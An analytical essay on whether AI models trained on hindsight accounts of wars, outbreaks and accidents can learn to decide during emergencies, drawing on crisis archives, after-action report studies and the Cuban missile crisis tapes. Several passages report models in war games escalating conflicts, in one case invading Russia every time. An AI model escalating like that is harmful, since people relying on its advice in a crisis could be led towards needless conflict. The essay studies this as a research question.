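# What AI models can and cannot learn about emergencies from accounts written afterwards

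## The argument and the two kinds of crisis record

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from text that people have written. Most of what the public can read about wars, epidemics, industrial accidents and financial panics was written afterwards, by people who knew the outcome. This is the basis for an argument that a model trained on many explanations of past emergencies may have learned how to explain emergencies without learning how to make decisions during one. The argument matters wherever people want a model's advice during an emergency, whether in a hospital, a control room or a defence ministry.

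An invented incident shows how the two kinds of text differ. The duty engineer at a town's water works keeps this log one night:

- 02:10. Chlorine sensor 3 high. Third alarm this week. First two were false.
- 02:14. Sensor 4, same room, normal. Sent Ortiz to look.
- 02:21. Ortiz smells chlorine at the door.
- 02:26. Ortiz takes that back. Could be the cleaning store.
- 02:31. Caller on Mill Lane has burning eyes. But isn't Mill Lane upwind?
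- 02:33. Fire service wants a yes or no on evacuating Mill Lane by 02:45.
- 02:44. Told them yes. Not sure.

A year later the water company publishes its review:

> At 02:10 a corroded valve began to leak chlorine. Sensor 3 registered the leak. Sensor 4 had failed some weeks earlier. A technician smelled gas at 02:21, and at 02:31 a resident complained of burning eyes. The duty engineer did not order an evacuation until 02:44. Eleven residents needed hospital treatment.

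Every sentence of the review is true, but it leaves out the two false alarms, Ortiz's retraction, the fire service's deadline and the puzzle about the wind. It also mentions the dead sensor near the top, although nobody in the control room knew about it, and this makes the thirty-four minutes look like dithering.

The log is a *live record*, meaning a document, recording or data stream from a time when the outcome was still unknown. The review is a *retrospective account*, meaning a text about a crisis by someone who knew how the crisis, or the part described, had turned out. An organisation's review of its own response after an emergency is usually called an *after-action report*. The engineer's *decision context* is the information, options, deadlines and doubts she faced when she made her choice. Her *information set* is everything she could have known at that time, which would include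 an unread maintenance note about sensor 4 if there was one in a drawer.

With economic data, researchers can sometimes reconstruct exactly what information was available on a given date. For *HindsightBench*, a method for detecting whether models bring later knowledge into dated decisions, Jia (2026) rebuilt 258 monthly snapshots of the economy from archived editions of official statistics. Each snapshot contains what the agencies had published by that date, without later revisions. Nobody can do this for a night at a water works unless the log survives.

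### From the text to the agent

A language model first learns from a *pretraining corpus*, a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Training software gives the model a passage, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual word a little more probable. Over trillions of repetitions, the model picks up grammar, facts and styles of argument, because these all help it predict the next word. Developers then train it further with example answers and rewards for good results. They may also connect it to tools so that it can act as an agent, for example by reading an alarm, sending a message or shutting a valve.

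The agent still chooses its actions by producing text. If the corpus contains few alarms that came to nothing, pretraining makes disaster the likely continuation of an alarm, and the agent may expect the same in a control room where most alarms signal nothing serious.

Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Most public text about crises is retrospective.
2. Retrospective text leaves out the decision context or alters it.
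3. A model that learns from such text acquires gaps in the same places.
4. Later training does not fill those gaps.

The conclusion depends on all four. Archival research can establish what the documents contain, but finding out whether a model inherits their gaps takes experiments, and so far the evidence is more anecdotal than measured. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) mentions a set of Napoleonic war games in which the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of the situation on the board. The model appears to have been following the history books, but the paper acknowledges that the testing was limited.

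### Three defects

The phrase "leaves out or alters" covers three faults, and one can occur without the others. For example, a cockpit recording that investigators release only because the aircraft crashed is a good live record of an unrepresentative flight.

An author writing afterwards knows the outcome. This affects which facts seem worth mentioning, and it invites two errors that psychologists have measured in people: *hindsight bias*, judging an outcome more foreseeable once one knows it, and *outcome bias*, judging a decision by how it turned out when nobody could have known the outcome. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, use the 1930s as their example. People at the time had incomplete and often contradictory signals and could not tell which would prove decisive, though the road to the Second World War can look almost inevitable in hindsight.

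Selection is a separate problem. False alarms rarely lead to published reviews. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, whose team ran war games with older language models (GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-2), suspects that this kind of gap is why the models kept escalating. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, her team thinks the literature dwells on conflict and rarely covers peaceful resolutions in detail, so the models have few "non-events" to learn from. The site's example of a neglected peaceful resolution is the Cuban Missile Crisis, although much has been written about it. Selection also occurs within accounts of a single event. The review of the chlorine leak includes the signals that pointed the right way and omits most of the others.

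Another complaint, which applies to far more than crises, is that written accounts leave out the waiting, the questions, the mistakes and the corrections. *Process vs. Product*, an essay written when GPT-4 was the leading model, argues that models are trained on finished books and working code without the drafting and debugging that produced them. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in mathematics by having GPT-4o-mini write the unstated reasoning into mathematical web pages and then training a small model on the result. It solved 25.4% of the problems in MATH, a standard test, against 5.7% for a model trained on the raw pages. A model trained on step-by-step paraphrases of the same pages solved 19.4%, so a good part of the gain came from spelling things out in any form.

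Those figures only partly support the argument, because they show that missing steps do hurt a model's training but that another model can restore them. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) applies a similar repair to scraped web text, instructing a model to add the contexts and actions that the author left unstated. The repair looks much less promising for accounts of crises. A model can work out the missing lines of a proof from what is on the page, but it could not work out from the water company's review that Ortiz took back his report. A model that fills in the engineer's thoughts after reading about the eleven hospital cases would also be writing in hindsight.

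### What an agent would learn badly

If the argument is right, the damage should show up in four places.

**How often alarms are false.** Suppose the water works logs 200 chlorine alarms in ten years, 4 of them real, and that all 4 real ones but only 6 of the false ones ever reach print. In the logs 2% of alarms are real; in print, 40%. Suppose also that a missed leak costs nine times as much as a needless evacuation. Evacuating is then the better choice whenever the probability of a leak, *p*, satisfies

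*p* > cost of needless evacuation / (cost of needless evacuation + cost of missed leak) = 1/(1 + 9) = 10%.

When an alarm is the only evidence, an agent using the figure from the logs sends someone to look, while an agent using the printed figure evacuates the street every time.

**When to wait or seek information.** Retrospective accounts include the facts that turned out to matter but not the search for them. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, measured something close to this with medical cases. When a model had to request facts without knowing what they would show, it reached the right diagnosis in 33.1% of 181 cases after three requests. When the same model saw the whole case except the diagnosis and picked out the most useful facts, three of them were enough in 73.5% of cases. Part of the difference arose because a quarter of all requests were for something the model already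 had. But even with the number of facts held equal, the facts chosen in retrospect led to the right diagnosis in 63.0% of cases.

The gap is large, but it does not show that the training text caused it. Choosing among results already given is easier than guessing which test to order, and physicians would presumably show some gap too.

**How far to revise a belief on ambiguous evidence.** Li and colleagues cite little evidence on this, but one earlier study they cite, EvolveCast, found that models revise their forecasts too cautiously and inconsistently. One would expect a model that learned from many reviews to overreact instead, because reviews make weak signs look strong. In the log, the smell of chlorine raises the odds of a leak and the retraction lowers them again, while the review treats the smell simply as a sign of the leak. Perhaps a model that has rarely read about people changing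 their minds sometimes revises too much and sometimes too little.

**How to act on conflicting reports before a deadline.** When two sensors disagreed, the engineer had twelve minutes, until 02:45, to decide which one to believe. The company wrote its review after someone had opened up sensor 4 and found out which reading was right, so the reader never has to choose between them under time pressure.

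A further problem for anyone learning from the actions themselves is that the record may omit the reasons for them. The engineer sent Ortiz instead of evacuating at once partly because of the two false alarms, but the review mentions neither the errand nor her reason for it. Statisticians use the term *latent confounder* for a fact that influenced the recorded actions but is hidden from the learner.

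### Does later training repair it?

The claim that later training leaves the gaps open is the weakest of the four premises, although it has some support. In a controlled experiment, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) traces models' cognitive biases mainly to pretraining and less to later instruction data. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two safety studies in which behaviour learned in pretraining was harder to remove than behaviour learned later. Neither result concerns emergencies, but both suggest that what a model learns in pretraining persists through later training.

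The later training data can also bring in hindsight of its own. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes a system for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One part of the system learned to write rationales for treatment from explanations by a "teacher" model, and the teacher had seen each patient's whole course and outcome. The developers deleted the explicit outcomes and rebuilt the explanations from past evidence only. Even so, they could not rule out that some hindsight remained. (The part that chose the treatments was separate.)

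However, the fact that something is rare on the web no longer implies that models will always be bad at it. The essay *LLMs Aren’t Just “Trained On the Internet” Anymore* (2024) made this objection more than two years ago. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) studies the same kind of choice as the evacuation example, where the threshold for acting depends on how bad each of the two possible errors would be. Small models did badly at first, acting against their own stated beliefs, but targeted training made them much more coherent, even on subjects outside the training set. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) goes further towards a remedy. The model gets hospital notes only up to a given moment and has to predict what comes next. The outcome is used to grade the prediction and is left out of the text the model gets.

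Researchers disagree about whether later training mainly draws out abilities the model already has or produces new behaviour, as *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes. Even so, the claim that later training cannot fill the gaps looks too strong. It is more defensible to say that developers have not filled them, because a remedy like the one with hospital notes requires live records, and developers probably have few of these for most wars and panics.

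### Two questions to ask of any text

The log and the review have been the only examples so far, but many documents resemble neither. It helps to ask separately whether the author knew the outcome when writing and whether the author was making the decisions.

| | Author was deciding | Author was not deciding |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome unknown** | duty log, cockpit recording, orders sent during the crisis | breaking news, bystanders' posts |
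| **Outcome known** | memoir, a commander's testimony to an inquiry | history book, inquiry report, encyclopaedia article |

Some documents don't fit neatly into either kind. A *situation report* is a short periodic summary of what responders believe is happening. It comes out during the emergency and often needs correcting later, but its author is usually a staff member informing someone else's decision. *Telemetry* consists of the measurements, logs and request traces that a computer system records automatically while running. It has no author and doesn't record anyone's doubts.

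Breaking news is the important case because so much of it is public. For breaking news, the answer to both questions is no. The first premise therefore needs careful wording, since a corpus with plenty of news contains plenty of text by people who did not know the ending. News mostly lacks the decision context. A reporter outside the water works can describe the confusion on Mill Lane, but the reporter's own deadline is for deciding what to print. When Li and colleagues gave models only the news available at each of eleven moments in the 2026 Middle East conflict, the models had the information of an attentive newspaper reader, which is much less than a general would have.

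News has a second limitation as training material, which is that the model may have been trained on the outcome of a story that the journalist wrote without knowing it. *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* (2026) raises the point about share-price research: a model whose training text runs through 2025 may already have been trained on the result of a clinical trial that a 2021 article describes as pending. A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. For events before the cutoff, a researcher can only tell the model to reason as if it did not know what followed (*simulated ignorance*). For events after it, the model has no information about what happened (*true ignorance*), which is why Li and colleagues chose a war that began after their models' cutoffs.

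### Who makes the argument

No single publication seems to state all four premises and draw the conclusion. The argument has to be put together from the psychology of hindsight, the study of archives, machine-learning theory and experiments on models. Most of this work was done for other purposes.

The nearest thing to a full statement of the argument is *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), which covers only nuclear strategy. Panda and Reddie argue that the writing available for training leans heavily towards threats and resolve, and that states exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. They add that the private discussions in which officials probe the limits of those threats probably never reach the corpus. This is the argument's account of missing decision contexts, applied to one field. They offer it as a plausible explanation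 for why models escalate in war games, and acknowledge the uncertainty. League and Dawson suspect that the rules of the games cause the escalation instead. In their few runs, the models kept finding ways out of the crisis until one side received an explicit instruction to settle the dispute on its terms.

Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* makes a related but separate argument. It warns against basing predictions on historical data, and recalls that in 1962 CIA analysts wrongly concluded there were no offensive Soviet missiles in Cuba because Moscow had never done anything like that before. A system that learned only from history would tend to make the same mistake. That objection is about novelty, and it would hold even if every document in the corpus were a live record, because the analysts made their mistake without hindsight.

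## Which crisis documents are public and what they leave out

The argument's first premise is that most public text about crises is written afterwards. Emergencies produce plenty of live records, so whether the premise holds depends largely on who can read those records, how soon, and whether they ever reach a pretraining corpus.

Developers take much of their training text from web crawls, in which a program follows links and saves what it finds. A crawler normally misses anything behind a login, and developers tend to discard scans and database files because they are hard to turn into clean text. So a public document can still be absent from the corpus. Nobody has searched a corpus for all the documents in the table, so the last column is a judgement based on each document's format and access rules.

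| Document | Who writes it | Outcome known? | When it becomes public | Format | Could a crawl contain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified cables and military logs | Diplomats, duty officers | No | Usually after 25 years or more | Scans, PDFs | Old ones, in part |
| Leaked war logs | Military units | No | One to six years after the events | Database files, web pages | Yes |
| Emergency-centre logs | Duty staff | No | On request, if at all | Exports, audio | Rarely |
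| Company incident channels | Engineers on call | No | Almost never | Chat messages | Only after a court or regulator releases them |
| Hospital notes | Doctors and nurses | No | Never, except to approved researchers | De-identified text | No |
| WHO Event Information Site | WHO, from governments' reports | No | Never, as a rule | Restricted website | No |
| WHO Disease Outbreak News | WHO epidemiologists | No | During the outbreak | Web pages | Yes |
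| Humanitarian situation reports | Aid organisations | No | During the emergency | Web pages, PDFs | In part |
| US incident status reports (ICS-209) | Incident management staff | No | In yearly archives | Database files | Probably not |
| Cockpit voice transcripts | Crew speak, investigators transcribe | No | Months to a year or more | PDFs | Yes |
| Central-bank transcripts | Officials speak, staff transcribe | No | After about five years in the US | PDFs | Yes |
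| News and live blogs | Reporters | No | At once | Web pages | Yes, where publishers allow it |
| After-action reports | Responding agencies, contractors | Yes | Months to years, if at all | PDFs | In part |
| Memoirs, inquiry reports, histories | Participants, commissions, scholars | Yes | Years | Books, PDFs, web pages | Yes, apart from some books |

### Records that stay closed

Records of war and diplomacy take the longest to become public. In the United States, Executive Order 13526 provides for automatic declassification after 25 years, but agencies can exempt material such as current war plans or the names of intelligence sources. In 2026, automatic declassification therefore covers only records from about 2000 or earlier. A large amount of what officials said and wrote during the Cuban missile crisis is public, but most cables about this century's wars are still secret.

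Leaks have made public many records written during wars. In 2010 WikiLeaks published more than 75,000 US military reports from Afghanistan and almost 392,000 from Iraq, mostly from 2004 to 2009, and then began to release some 250,000 diplomatic cables. Soldiers and diplomats wrote these without knowing how the wars would end, and copies have been on the web ever since. Most of the military reports are only a few lines long, though, and they tend to record what happened to a patrol, with little about why an officer sent it out.

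The logs of local emergency centres contain callers' names, addresses and medical details, so privacy is the usual reason for withholding them. Many American states allow the public to request these records, but the agency removes personal details before releasing them and may delete the originals when a retention period ends. The logs do not become public automatically on a set date.

Companies withhold crisis records for commercial reasons. The chat channel in which engineers work on an outage may show customers' data or security weaknesses, and it could become evidence in a lawsuit. The public gets short notices on a status page and sometimes a polished review later. Telemetry usually stays private too. One exception is the internal email of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. An American energy regulator released the emails in 2003, including messages sent as the company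 headed for bankruptcy, and they are now in the Pile, a well-known open training corpus from 2020.

Privacy law keeps hospital notes from the public. Researchers can use collections such as the emergency-room notes in ER-Reason only after agreeing to terms that keep the text off the open web, and this restriction does not expire.

The World Health Organization (WHO) is an unusually clear case because it runs both a closed channel and a public one. Lata, Saad Duque and colleagues (2024) give an insider account of both in *Disseminating information on acute public health events globally*. Governments report outbreaks to WHO under a treaty, the International Health Regulations. WHO then posts information on its Event Information Site, which only each country's designated contact point can open. WHO must not share certain information, even with other governments, until the affected country agrees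 or another condition applies, such as a declared international emergency or confirmed spread across borders.

WHO publishes a separate series, Disease Outbreak News, for the public. Staff usually draft each item from the confidential posting, but they leave some of it out. One criterion for publishing is whether news of the event is already public, so an alarm that comes to nothing before anyone else reports it may leave only a confidential posting. The selection problem therefore also affects records written during an event.

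### Live records anyone can read

The World Health Organization's Disease Outbreak News is serious evidence against the premise that public accounts of emergencies are written afterwards. The first item, a single paragraph about cholera in Burundi, appeared on 22 January 1996. *Reporting trends and seasonality in the World Health Organization's Disease Outbreak News* (Quah, Jin and Hammer, 2026) counts 3,077 items by the end of 2023. Each item now has seven sections, including a risk assessment in which WHO staff judge how far the outbreak may spread before anyone can know. These forecasts come from people with a role in the response and appear on an open web page that gets about 2.6 million visits a year. *The World Health Organization's Disease Outbreak News* (Carlson, Boyce and colleagues, 2023) presents an annotated database of the items up to 2019.

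The series would be a poor guide to how common each disease is. Quah and colleagues found 349 items on Ebola and 79 on dengue, although dengue infects far more people, and they warn researchers that WHO publishes selectively. Each item also goes through several rounds of comment and needs a senior epidemiologist's clearance, which presumably removes much of the argument and doubt. When WHO finds a factual error, it updates the page and issues an erratum, so a later crawl may collect only the corrected text.

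Humanitarian agencies publish much more. ReliefWeb, a website run by the United Nations humanitarian office, collects situation reports, assessments and maps from aid organisations. According to its *FAQ*, it has posted reports continuously since 1996 and also has UN reports on major disasters from the 1980s. ReliefWeb's *2025*, a review of that year, puts the collection at more than 1.1 million items from almost 8,000 organisations, or about 1.2 terabytes. Not all of these are situation reports, but it is still hard to call live records of floods and famines "largely absent" from public view. In 2025, budget cuts across the aid sector reduced the number of updates by about 20%.

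The documents also differ from news. *Verifiable Disaster Storylines and Causal Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a system that assembles sourced accounts of disasters. The system uses ReliefWeb documents in addition to news because its developers believe these documents often contain field data and operational detail that news channels lack.

Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, measured a similar gap with social media. The study searched each day's collected tweets for the numbers in that day's official reports on Cyclone Idai and Hurricanes Irma and Maria. It found between 14.3% and 19.6% of them, depending on the storm. Many of these matches were coincidences, as only 4 of 25 checked by hand meant the same thing in both sources. The software also marked some numbers as missing that were in the tweets (5 of 50 checked). Correcting for both errors gives an estimate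 of around 11%, though the samples are too small for it to be reliable. A corpus containing every public post about a cyclone could therefore still lack most of the numbers that relief coordinators were tracking.

It is uncertain whether crawlers have collected ReliefWeb. The ReliefWeb API requires programs to give an approved name with every request. Kumar had no approval, and the ordinary site responded to scripted requests with a test meant to stop bots, so the study's 125 documents were downloaded manually. Crawlers may have had easier access in earlier years. A research collection also contains the full text of about a million ReliefWeb reports in English, French and Spanish, so a developer who wanted this material could probably get it by asking.

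A language model that catalogued 56 reports on Cyclone Idai for Kumar found language about revising earlier figures in at least 12 of them. The model had been told to look for such language, but the reports did contain it. According to the argument, the corpus should lack such records of people changing their minds in public. The study's template for a good report leaves them out, however. The procedure kept only the 25 most widespread groups of codes for review, and the final template's 15 categories include none for hedging, so a model following it would have no heading for unconfirmed information.

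### A form for every large fire

The most systematic public record written during emergencies is probably the Incident Status Summary (ICS-209), an American form. The team in charge files one for each operational period when an incident is large or likely to compete for scarce crews and equipment. *All-hazards dataset mined from the US National Incident Management System 1999–2020* (St. Denis, Short and colleagues, 2023) presents a cleaned version of the archive, called ICS-209-PLUS, with 187,160 reports on 35,170 incidents, about five per incident. All but 692 of the incidents are wildland fires; the rest include hurricanes, floods, chemical releases and civil unrest.

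The form comes closer to a decision context than most public documents. Besides the size of the fire and the crews at work, it has fields for critical needs, planned actions, expected spread, projected final size and cost, and the expected containment date. Someone with the whole series can compare each projection with what happened, and could use the results to train a forecasting model on fires, as one group did with hospital notes.

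It still falls short of the water-works log. A planning or situation officer typically fills in the form to inform decision-makers higher up, and St. Denis and colleagues list no data element for options the team considered and rejected. The archive also leaves out most wildfires, because a fire generally needs a form only once it passes 100 acres of timber or 300 acres of grass or brush, and only 1–2% get that large. A model trained on the archive would learn a lot about how big fires develop but nearly nothing about how often small ones go out. The archive is incomplete even for big fires, because large incidents did not have to use the national reporting system until the 2006 fiscal year, and the published data may exclude records with sensitive information.

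When cleaning the data, St. Denis and colleagues smoothed some values across successive reports. This is sensible for studying fires, but it could also remove the errors and sudden jumps that a commander had to work with, so the raw files are a better source for studying decisions.

Those files are public, but they are database tables, and St. Denis and colleagues had to download them by hand because they could not automate the process. *Two and a half decades of United States wildfire burn zone disaster data* reports that, as of last year, the government's wildfire website offered yearly backups for 1999 through 2024, while more recent forms required access to a separate data service. A general web crawl has probably picked up little of this data. If so, the gap comes from what developers chose to collect, and they could fill it without anyone declassifying anything.

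### The few transcripts of people deciding

Transcripts are the best public record of what people say while they are making a decision. American law bars the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, from publishing cockpit voice recordings, to protect the crew's privacy. The Board does publish a transcript of the relevant parts, usually when it holds a hearing or releases most of its factual reports, which can take months or more than a year. The Federal Reserve withholds transcripts of its policy meetings for about five years, partly so that officials can speak freely. In both kinds of transcript, the speakers are arguing about what to do and don't yet know the outcome. But there are a few thousand of these documents at most, compared with more than a million items on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information site, and they cover only two narrow occupations.

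Daily news coverage is by far the largest body of text that people write during emergencies, though most of it comes from reporters who aren't present where decisions are made. The timed entries of a live blog also preserve the order in which claims were reported and disproved. Many publishers now block AI developers' crawlers or charge for access, but they allowed crawling for years.

### How far to trust after-action reports

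People who study after-action reports are critical of them, even though these reports are written to pass on experience and so should teach more than other crisis documents. For *Lessons We Don't Learn*, Donahue and Tuohy (2006) reviewed 21 reports and related documents on events such as Hurricane Katrina and the Oklahoma City bombing, then spent a day with eleven senior incident managers, most of them chiefs in fire or police departments. Different agencies often write separate reports on the same incident, and these can conflict so badly that one participant said, "sometimes you wonder if people were on the same incident." No independent reviewer checks which version is right.

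The managers worried more about candour. An agency that admits a mistake risks punishment, so reports leave out the detail that would make a lesson usable. The managers also complained that reports dwell on what went wrong without explaining what would have worked, and that agencies seldom write formal reports on small incidents. They wanted to hear about near misses. In aviation, the Aviation Safety Reporting System partly meets this need. Pilots and controllers send it confidential accounts of unsafe situations, including many that ended harmlessly, and NASA publishes versions without names online. These accounts are also written afterwards, but they were not selected because a disaster occurred.

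Donahue and Tuohy are open about the limits of their evidence. They looked for the lessons each report highlighted, did not use a formal coding scheme, and relied mainly on the managers' testimony for the causes. They did not compare any report with a recording of the same event, so their study can't show how often reports are inaccurate.

*Use of After Action Reports (AARs) to Promote Organizational and Systems Learning* (Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger, 2012) examined 91 reports from a federal online repository, 55 on the 2009–2010 influenza pandemic and 36 on three hurricanes. Two reviewers coded the reports independently, then settled their differences. Many recommendations were too vague to act on. One agency recommended giving information "in an effective way", without explaining what would be effective. Many reports had no specific examples and no analysis of root causes. Over 90% of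 the hurricane reports contained no observations about warning the public, which seems a serious omission for a hurricane. The reports were probably better than average, because the reviewers included only those with some structure and enough information to analyse.

Some of the complaints in those 91 reports were about records made during the emergency. Of 179 statements about running emergency operations centres, 14% concerned trouble with situation reports, most often that staff could not gather the data and so produced fragmented, inconsistent reports. The after-action reports mention these fragments but don't reproduce them. Although the fragments are a nuisance for historians, they are useful to anyone who wants to know what deciding was like, because they were what officials had in front of them.

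The political scientist Thomas Birkland takes a harsher view. His *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009) argues that "lessons learned" documents often exist to prove that someone in authority has done something, and that people generally ignore them after publication. His later summary, *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?*, gives the White House report on Katrina as an example of an incomplete investigation that states the obvious or hides officials' mistakes. Donahue and Tuohy, who included that report among the 21 documents they reviewed, quote its admission that federal command arrangements failed. Both readings can be right, because a report may concede a general failure and still protect the people responsible for it.

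Birkland offers a theory of why such documents arise but doesn't establish what share of them deserve the label. Some have clearly been used. Birkland praises the board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia, whose findings led NASA to inspect heat shields much more closely. Donahue and Tuohy's managers recalled that every police tactical team in the country changed its procedures within eighteen months of the Columbine school shooting, which the police admitted they had handled badly. A 2019 review, *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security*, concludes that these reviews have considerable promise when organisations choose incidents for their learning value, include a broad range of perspectives and allow time for reflection. It also lists liability and political reactions among the barriers.

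The best defence of retrospective reports is that they often preserve records made during the crisis that the public would otherwise never see. The Columbia board reprinted emails in which engineers asked for pictures of the damaged wing while the shuttle was still in orbit. The 9/11 Commission quoted timed exchanges between air traffic controllers and the military. Excluding every document written after the outcome would exclude these records too. But the investigators chose the extracts knowing which emails had turned out to matter.

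Many after-action reports may not be in a model's training corpus. Donahue and Tuohy found that reports were mostly distributed informally and that responders generally had to go looking for them. Documents that are hard even for responders to find are unlikely to explain a model's habits. If retrospective text does dominate the corpus, histories, encyclopaedia articles and later news coverage probably account for more of it than after-action reports do.

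### Nobody has counted

Researchers could test the premise directly by sampling crisis passages from an open training corpus and labeling each by whether its author knew the outcome. No such audit seems to exist, so the premise rests on an inventory like the one above.

The labelling would be tedious but possible. It would have to be done passage by passage, because an inquiry report may contain a radio log on one page and a judgement made afterwards on the next. Each outcome would also need its own date, because crises have several. A story filed after an earthquake but before a dam fails is retrospective about the earthquake but not about the dam failure. The auditors should use the filtered corpus, because many developers keep only text that resembles textbooks or encyclopaedias and so may discard duty logs.

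The audit's result would probably depend mainly on news coverage, which together with situation reports might make the premise false, at least for disasters and epidemics. If the auditors counted only text written during a crisis by the people making the decisions, very little would qualify beyond some transcripts, some leaked logs and the Enron emails. The premise is therefore much safer as a claim about who wrote the text than about when.

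## Three emergencies compared in memoir, report and recording

The argument's second premise is that accounts written afterwards leave out or alter what the decision-maker faced. Anyone can check this when both a recording and a later account of an event survive, but that is rare. Both survive for three American emergencies: one Saturday of the Cuban missile crisis, the Federal Reserve's meeting on the day after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, and the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the cruiser USS Vincennes.

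### The White House, 27 October 1962

President Kennedy spent much of the missile crisis with a group of advisers called the ExComm, and he secretly taped their meetings. His brother Robert, the attorney general, belonged to the group and wrote a memoir, *Thirteen Days*. A White House aide who read a draft in 1964 reportedly said, "I thought Jack was President during the missile crisis." The book appeared in 1969, the year after Robert was assassinated. According to Bunk's *The Day Nuclear War Almost Broke Out*, it became the most influential account of the crisis.

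On Friday 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent a long private letter in which he vaguely proposed to withdraw his missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. On Saturday morning Moscow broadcast another letter, in which he also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. In the traditional story, Robert Kennedy had the idea of accepting the Friday offer and ignoring the Saturday one. Historians call this the Trollope ploy, after a plot device in Anthony Trollope's novels in which a woman treats a squeeze of the hand as a proposal of marriage.

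*October 27, 1962* (Bundy and Blight, 1987) contains an abridged transcript of that Saturday's meetings. McGeorge Bundy, who attended as the President's national security adviser, transcribed the tapes himself. At the start of the transcript, the President reads out a news report about Turkey, and somebody asks whether Khrushchev really said that. For a while nobody knows whether the news agency has garbled Friday's letter or whether there is a new one.

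The President quickly concludes that most of the world will think a swap of missiles fair. He keeps asking what his officials have told the Turks. They have said nothing, because they feared the news would spread through NATO. Bundy warns that America's allies would feel sold out. The President replies that once the shooting starts, the same allies will wish they had taken the trade. He also considers how a war would look afterwards if a swap could have prevented it: "I don't see how we'll have a very good war." He expects people to judge his choice by its outcome, and he counts that in favour of the trade.

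Several people suggested answering Friday's letter. Bundy raised the idea within minutes, and Edward Martin of the State Department, the President's counsel Theodore Sorensen and Llewellyn Thompson, the group's Soviet specialist, argued for some version of it later. Early on, Robert Kennedy suggested a counter-offer that also covered Turkey, with inspections on both sides. A colleague told him it was too complicated, and he disagreed. In the afternoon, though, he argued plainly for accepting the Friday offer, and on the tape both Bundy and Sorensen credit him with that formula. The memoir's claim therefore has a basis, but it gives him too much credit.

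The memoir and the tape also differ in mood. In *Thirteen Days*, exhausted men argue almost to breaking point until the President sends Robert Kennedy and Sorensen out to write an alternative reply. On the tape, Robert Kennedy himself suggests working on the draft somewhere the President can't pick at it, and the transcript records prolonged laughter. People laugh when they are exhausted, so the memoir may still be right about the strain. But Bundy, who listened to the tapes repeatedly, heard no one raise their voice in anger.

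#### The spy plane

The memoir also changes the order of events. That day a missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Blight points out that *Thirteen Days* misleadingly suggests that this news came before the President approved the reply to the Friday letter. On the tape, the President approved the reply well before the group heard about the plane, and Robert Kennedy had already gone to discuss it with the ambassador to the United Nations. In the memoir, the pilot's death seems to frighten the group into finding a way out. But Blight finds acute urgency on the first pages of the transcript, long before the news.

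When the news arrived, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the group that the plane had been "found shot down". General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, understood that the wreckage was on land, but McNamara thought it was in the water. Some minutes later the President was still asking whether they could be sure anyone had shot it down, since they might safely say only that it was hours overdue. McNamara wanted to announce a shoot-down anyway, partly because it would justify an attack on the missile site the next morning. The advisers assumed that Soviet crews manned the site, and several took the shoot-down as a sign of new orders from Moscow. Historians later learned that Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without Moscow's permission.

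A history book might cover all this in one sentence: "Around midday a Soviet missile destroyed a U-2 over Cuba." The sentence would be accurate, but a reader could not learn from it that the President had to consider retaliation before he was certain what had happened.

#### The promise about Turkey

The most important decision of the day is not on the tape, because the President made it with a few of his advisers in an unrecorded meeting early that evening. They agreed that Robert Kennedy would tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the missiles in Turkey would be removed in due course, but that there could be no public deal. According to Bundy and Blight, probably only five other members of the ExComm knew about Robert Kennedy's visit when the group met again at nine o'clock.

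In *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy reports telling Dobrynin that the missiles would soon be gone but denies that this was a bargain. Sorensen, who edited the book, admitted in 1989 that Kennedy's diary had been explicit about the deal and that he had changed the passage because the deal was still secret. This alteration had nothing to do with hindsight, and it is the most serious one because readers learned for twenty years that firmness alone had succeeded, when in fact a concession had helped.

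The visit to Dobrynin came after the news about the U-2. So the loss of the plane may well have influenced how the crisis ended, though not in the way the memoir's sequence implies.

#### Stern and his critics

Sheldon Stern, then the historian at the John F. Kennedy Library, was the first person outside the ExComm to hear the tapes. He recalls in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings* that he began by assuming the memoir was basically accurate. He concludes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American Memory* (2012) that neither *Thirteen Days* nor the other participants' memoirs can be taken seriously as accurate accounts of the meetings. He regards the Trollope ploy as a good story that the tapes contradict, because the President kept returning to the Turkish trade against almost unanimous opposition. Blight gives the ploy more weight. In his reading, Thompson changed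 the course of the discussion by telling the President to his face that Khrushchev might still settle for the Friday terms.

Stern also argues that Robert Kennedy concealed how hawkish he had been. On 16 October, the first day of the meetings, he wondered aloud about finding a pretext for war and mentioned the *Maine*, the battleship whose sinking helped start the Spanish-American War.

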